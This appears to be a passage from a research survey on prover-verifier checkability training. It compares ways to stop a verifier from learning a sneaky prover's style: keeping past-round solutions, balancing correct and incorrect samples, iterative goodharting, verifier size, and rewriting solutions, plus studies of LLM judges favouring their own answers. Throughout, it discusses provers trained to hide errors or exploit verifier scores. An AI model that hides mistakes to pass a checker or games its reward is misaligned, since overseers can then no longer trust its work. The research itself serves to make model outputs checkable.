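Near-misses work by changing what the sneaky prover writes. Researchers can also leave its task unchanged and make its style less useful to the verifier. They can change which solutions the verifier learns from, train without roles, choose a verifier of a different size, or rewrite solutions before the verifier reads them.

### Keeping solutions from earlier rounds

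If old solutions disappear from the verifier's training data, a sneaky prover can return to an old style. Both language-model experiments therefore keep some old solutions. Kirchner and colleagues give each past round an equal share, but Kim and Lee weight round $i$ in proportion to $2^i$, so each round counts twice as much as the one before.

The table shows the shares after four rounds of prover training. The untrained prover counts as round 0 and, under the equal scheme, is assumed to get the same share as the others.

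| Source of the solutions | Equal shares | Doubling weights |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 (untrained) | 20% | 3% |
| Round 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Round 2 | 20% | 13% |
| Round 3 | 20% | 26% |
| Round 4 | 20% | 52% |

Giving every round an equal share of the training solutions protects better against the return of an old style. If each round instead gets twice the weight of the one before, round 0 supplies only one solution in 255 by round 7. That may still be enough for the verifier to keep recognising a conspicuous style. Kim and Lee's verifier learns from translations of about 128,000 solver solutions, so round 0 would still supply about 500 of them.

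Doubling weights prepare the verifier for the latest tricks better than equal shares do. Every prover starts its round from the same parameters, so the next sneaky prover will probably rediscover the last successful trick. Kirchner and colleagues keep the number of solutions per problem constant, so with equal shares the verifier sees fewer examples of the newest trick each round. Neither scheme takes much compute, since stored solutions can be reused and only the newest prover has to write new ones.

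Adding solutions from earlier rounds makes a style a less reliable sign of a wrong answer only if that style appears in both correct and incorrect solutions. In the chasing version of the toy game, the helpful prover keeps using style A, so the old solutions would only teach the verifier to reject more styles. If the helpful prover later switched to style B, correct solutions would use B too, and B would no longer reliably indicate a wrong answer.

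Solutions by a prover without a role help in the same way, and Kirchner and colleagues include some from the untrained prover. Kim and Lee's mixture has none, because even in round 0 the untrained model wrote its solutions in its two roles.

Neither group compared equal shares with doubling weights. Cai and colleagues' run without their critic's store of past answers supports keeping old solutions, but doesn't show how many to keep or whether keeping them reduces reliance on style.

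### Balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each role

The earlier formula implies that recognising the author doesn't help the verifier if both roles are right equally often. If half of the solutions in each role are correct, judging by author gives only 50% accuracy, so a verifier with the 85% check from the earlier example does best by relying on that check.

Kirchner and colleagues balance each prover in their mixture so that it contributes as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. They don't make clear whether they also do this within each role. One model plays both roles, so a prover could be balanced overall even if all its helpful solutions were correct and all its sneaky ones were wrong. They report in their appendix that correctness still correlated strongly with role, so they probably balanced the two roles together.

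Balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each role takes many more samples. If 5% of the sneaky prover's solutions are correct, collecting 50 correct ones takes about 1,000 samples. If the helpful prover is wrong 10% of the time, collecting 50 of its mistakes takes another 500. A balanced set of 200 solutions, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each prover, therefore needs about 1,500 samples. If only 1% of the sneaky prover's solutions were correct, it would have to write about 5,000 to produce its 50 correct ones.

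The sneaky prover's rare correct solutions may also be unrepresentative, because they may come mostly from easy problems. Suppose half of the problems are easy, and the sneaky prover is right on 9% of those but only 1% of the hard ones. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, 45 of the correct ones and about 24 of the incorrect ones would then come from easy problems. A verifier that accepted every solution to an easy problem and rejected the rest would be right in 71 of the 100 cases without checking any solution for correctness.

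This shortcut disappears if the loss compares only solutions to the same problem, as Kirchner and colleagues' loss does, because the difficulty is then the same for both solutions. But each role would need a correct and an incorrect solution to every problem. When preparing their human evaluation, Kirchner and colleagues found that about a third of the problems in each round had only correct or only incorrect solutions among 128 samples. If every solution had even a 5% chance of being the rarer kind, all 128 would be the same kind for only about one problem in 700. The chance must therefore vary widely between problems, and balancing within roles would exclude many problems.

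Earlier checkpoints of the sneaky prover, saved before its accuracy fell, would supply correct solutions with little extra work. But a prover's style can change during a round. If the correct sneaky solutions came from early checkpoints and the incorrect ones from late checkpoints, the verifier could learn to tell the early style from the late one. To prevent this, the training data would need a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each checkpoint.

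### When the verifier rejects everything

Balance between correct and incorrect solutions is a weaker condition than balance within each role, but training can fail badly without it. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to solve maths problems and verify its own solutions without an answer key. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer is provisionally treated as correct. The model then judges up to eight solutions with that answer, and training uses the problem only if most of the verdicts are favourable. For each verdict on the most common answer, the model also judges a solution with the least common answer, so the verifier practises equally on presumed right and presumed wrong answers.

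For comparison, Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method in which a model verifies and then revises its answers, without balancing right and wrong solutions. The verifier came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 0.45 to near zero, and then the accuracy of first attempts collapsed too. Pan and colleagues explain that solutions with the majority answer resemble each other, while wrong ones vary a lot, so the verifier overfits to the features of wrong solutions.

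The comparison doesn't isolate balance, because the two runs also used different learning algorithms: the unbalanced run used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and CoVerRL used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Still, there is a simple reason to expect balance to matter. If $p$ is the verifier's probability of accepting a solution, Pan and colleagues derive that GRPO pushes its verdict with a strength proportional to

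$$
\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)},
$$

towards acceptance for a presumed right answer and towards rejection for a presumed wrong one. A verifier that can't yet tell the two apart has the same $p$ for both. With equal numbers, the pushes on its general readiness to accept cancel out. With more wrong answers than right ones, they add up to a push towards rejecting everything.

By the same argument, such balance doesn't prevent a tell. The pushes cancel only for features that correct and incorrect solutions share. The verifier still learns any feature that differs between the two, whether a false product or a habit of phrasing. The first invented example of two separated provers was balanced in this way, yet the role alone gave an AUC of 0.9.

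A verifier that rejects everything also fails differently from one that relies on style. It ignores both style and maths, and its accuracy on a balanced test set makes the problem obvious. CoVerRL has no helpful and sneaky provers, so it can't show whether balancing within roles would work.

### Training without roles

Without a sneaky role, the verifier has no second prover style to recognise. Kirchner and colleagues removed the role in a procedure they call iterative goodharting. As in the goodharting attack, the prover's only reward is the verifier's score, so the prover eventually finds incorrect solutions that score highly. Each round ends when the prover's accuracy, averaged over the last 80 training steps, falls below 20%. The researchers then collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from checkpoints throughout the round and add them to the next verifier's training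 data.

The verifier generally became harder to exploit. Over the rounds, the prover needed more steps before its accuracy collapsed. One verifier, with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, sometimes got somewhat worse. For a verifier about three times that size, the balanced best-of-$n$ results also improved.

The gains carried over less well to provers that were rewarded for wrong answers. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with the SRC and CGC rewards, robustness increased in only some cases. This may be because iterative goodharting doesn't reward a prover for being wrong. The prover makes errors when they happen to score well, so the verifier gets less training on deliberately hidden errors.

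People did not become measurably better at judging the solutions over three rounds. This is weak evidence against iterative goodharting, because it comes from the flawed pilot with ten contractors. The pilot also used solutions from training with the thousandth-size verifier, one of the sizes that benefited least. Still, the method has no demonstrated benefit for human readers, who are the reason for wanting checkable solutions.

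Dropping the helpful and sneaky roles may not remove every stylistic cue to correctness either. The prover is mostly right early in a round and mostly wrong at the end. If its style drifts during the round, the verifier can learn to separate early solutions from late ones by style, as it could with helpful and sneaky provers. Drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each checkpoint would prevent this, but Kirchner and colleagues don't specify whether they balanced each checkpoint or only the whole collection.

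### Choosing the size of the verifier

A larger verifier gains little from recognising style better, since a very small classifier could often identify the prover's role already, and even perfect recognition gives only 92.5% accuracy in the earlier example. Checking correctness has no such limit, so extra capacity should go mainly into checking, at least until the checks are reliable enough for the verifier to follow them when they conflict with the style.

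The experiments support a larger verifier only up to a point. The table combines Kirchner and colleagues' results for training with roles under the SRC reward and for iterative goodharting.

| Verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's | Training with roles | Iterative goodharting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | unstable; weak prover, solutions hard to read | smaller benefit |
| 1/1,000 | prover and verifier both improve over the rounds | smaller benefit, with some setbacks |
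| about 1/300 to 1/100 | much the same as at 1/1,000 | largest benefit |
| equal | verifier stops becoming more robust; strong prover, solutions hard to read | smaller benefit |

With roles, training went similarly up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. The failures at the two ends probably have different causes. The smallest verifier may have been unable to check solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover may be able to follow solutions that people can't, in which case its approval can no longer substitute for a human reader's.

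These comparisons favour the thousandth-size verifier, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of past rounds for that size and reused it for the other sizes. Kim and Lee's preliminary run is consistent with the lower limit on verifier size. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters improved how readable the solutions looked only to a limited extent, so they used one with 1.5 billion. Neither group measured how reliance on style changes with the verifier's size.

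A verifier of the same size might be able to check more if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When Pan and colleagues removed this reasoning from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its verdicts were less accurate throughout training, and within 100 steps they shrank from more than 500 tokens to bare statements that the answer was right or wrong. But the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested with simple tricks were easier to fool when they reasoned first, so reasoning may also introduce new weaknesses.

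### Rewriting solutions before the verifier reads them

If another model rewrites every solution in one common style, the provers' own habits should matter less. The closest evidence comes from judges that favour their own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had language models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, with a short reason for each choice. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's in both orders, and the researchers kept only pairs with one correct answer and the same verdict both times. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, judges that recognised an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

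Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The table shows the effect on four of the nine judges. The last column also covers cases where the judge's own answer was correct.

| Judge | Recognises its own answer | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% | −0.26 |
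| Kimi-K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% | +0.05 |

Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-V3 (−2.80). The edits therefore helped judges reject their own wrong answers, but sometimes made them reject their own right ones too. In a blind comparison of 500 pairs, human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and the edited answers. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, which suggests that the edits worked mainly by hiding authorship. However, the gains did not closely track the loss of self-recognition. Mistral's model gained the most, although its ability to recognise its own answers hardly changed.

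A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers would read like its own. The judges became better at recognising their own answers and more likely to prefer their own wrong ones. Mahbub and Feng conclude that paraphrasing removed the differences in style but not in opinion, so the judge identified and chose the answer it agreed with. Style still mattered in another test, which swapped the reasons given for the two choices. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the competitor's correct choice when it came with reasons the judges had written themselves.

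Much of this apparent self-preference may have little to do with authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less often the judge chose it. On the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used, Llama-4-Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose the replacement. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chose their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers. Across all the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the control accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference.

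The results therefore give modest support for rewriting as a way to hide authorship. Authorship is harder to hide from a verifier in checkability training, because Mahbub and Feng's judges did not learn from the edited answers, while a verifier that trains on rewritten solutions can learn whatever differences the rewriting leaves. These could include the traces of authorship that Sun and colleagues could still detect in rephrased texts. For example, replacing two words with synonyms would do little to disguise a prover that begins most of its lines with "So" or "And".

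When rewriting a maths solution, the rewriter may correct an error such as 5 × 9 = 36. In training, the corrected solution would keep the label "incorrect", and the verifier would learn to reject correct solutions. In use, the verifier would approve the corrected version while the reader received the original, which still contains the error. This matters less for reading questions, where the choice of answer stays fixed.

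Automated tests can catch many such changes in computer code. In a second experiment, Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs, ran the old and new versions on the same tests, and discarded the 2% of cases where the output differed. For maths, an automated check can compare only the final answers. Kim and Lee's translator preserved nearly all of these but left out the addition in the library problem, so an unchanged answer doesn't guarantee that every step is still there. Discarding every solution whose answer changed would also skew the data. The errors a rewriter repairs are probably easy to notice, and a small verifier needs easy errors to start learning.

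Rewriting could also defeat the purpose of the game, which is to make the prover's own solutions easier to check. If the verifier scores only a rewritten version, a prover with a muddled layout can get as much reward as one that sets out its steps clearly, so the reward doesn't train provers to write for human readers.
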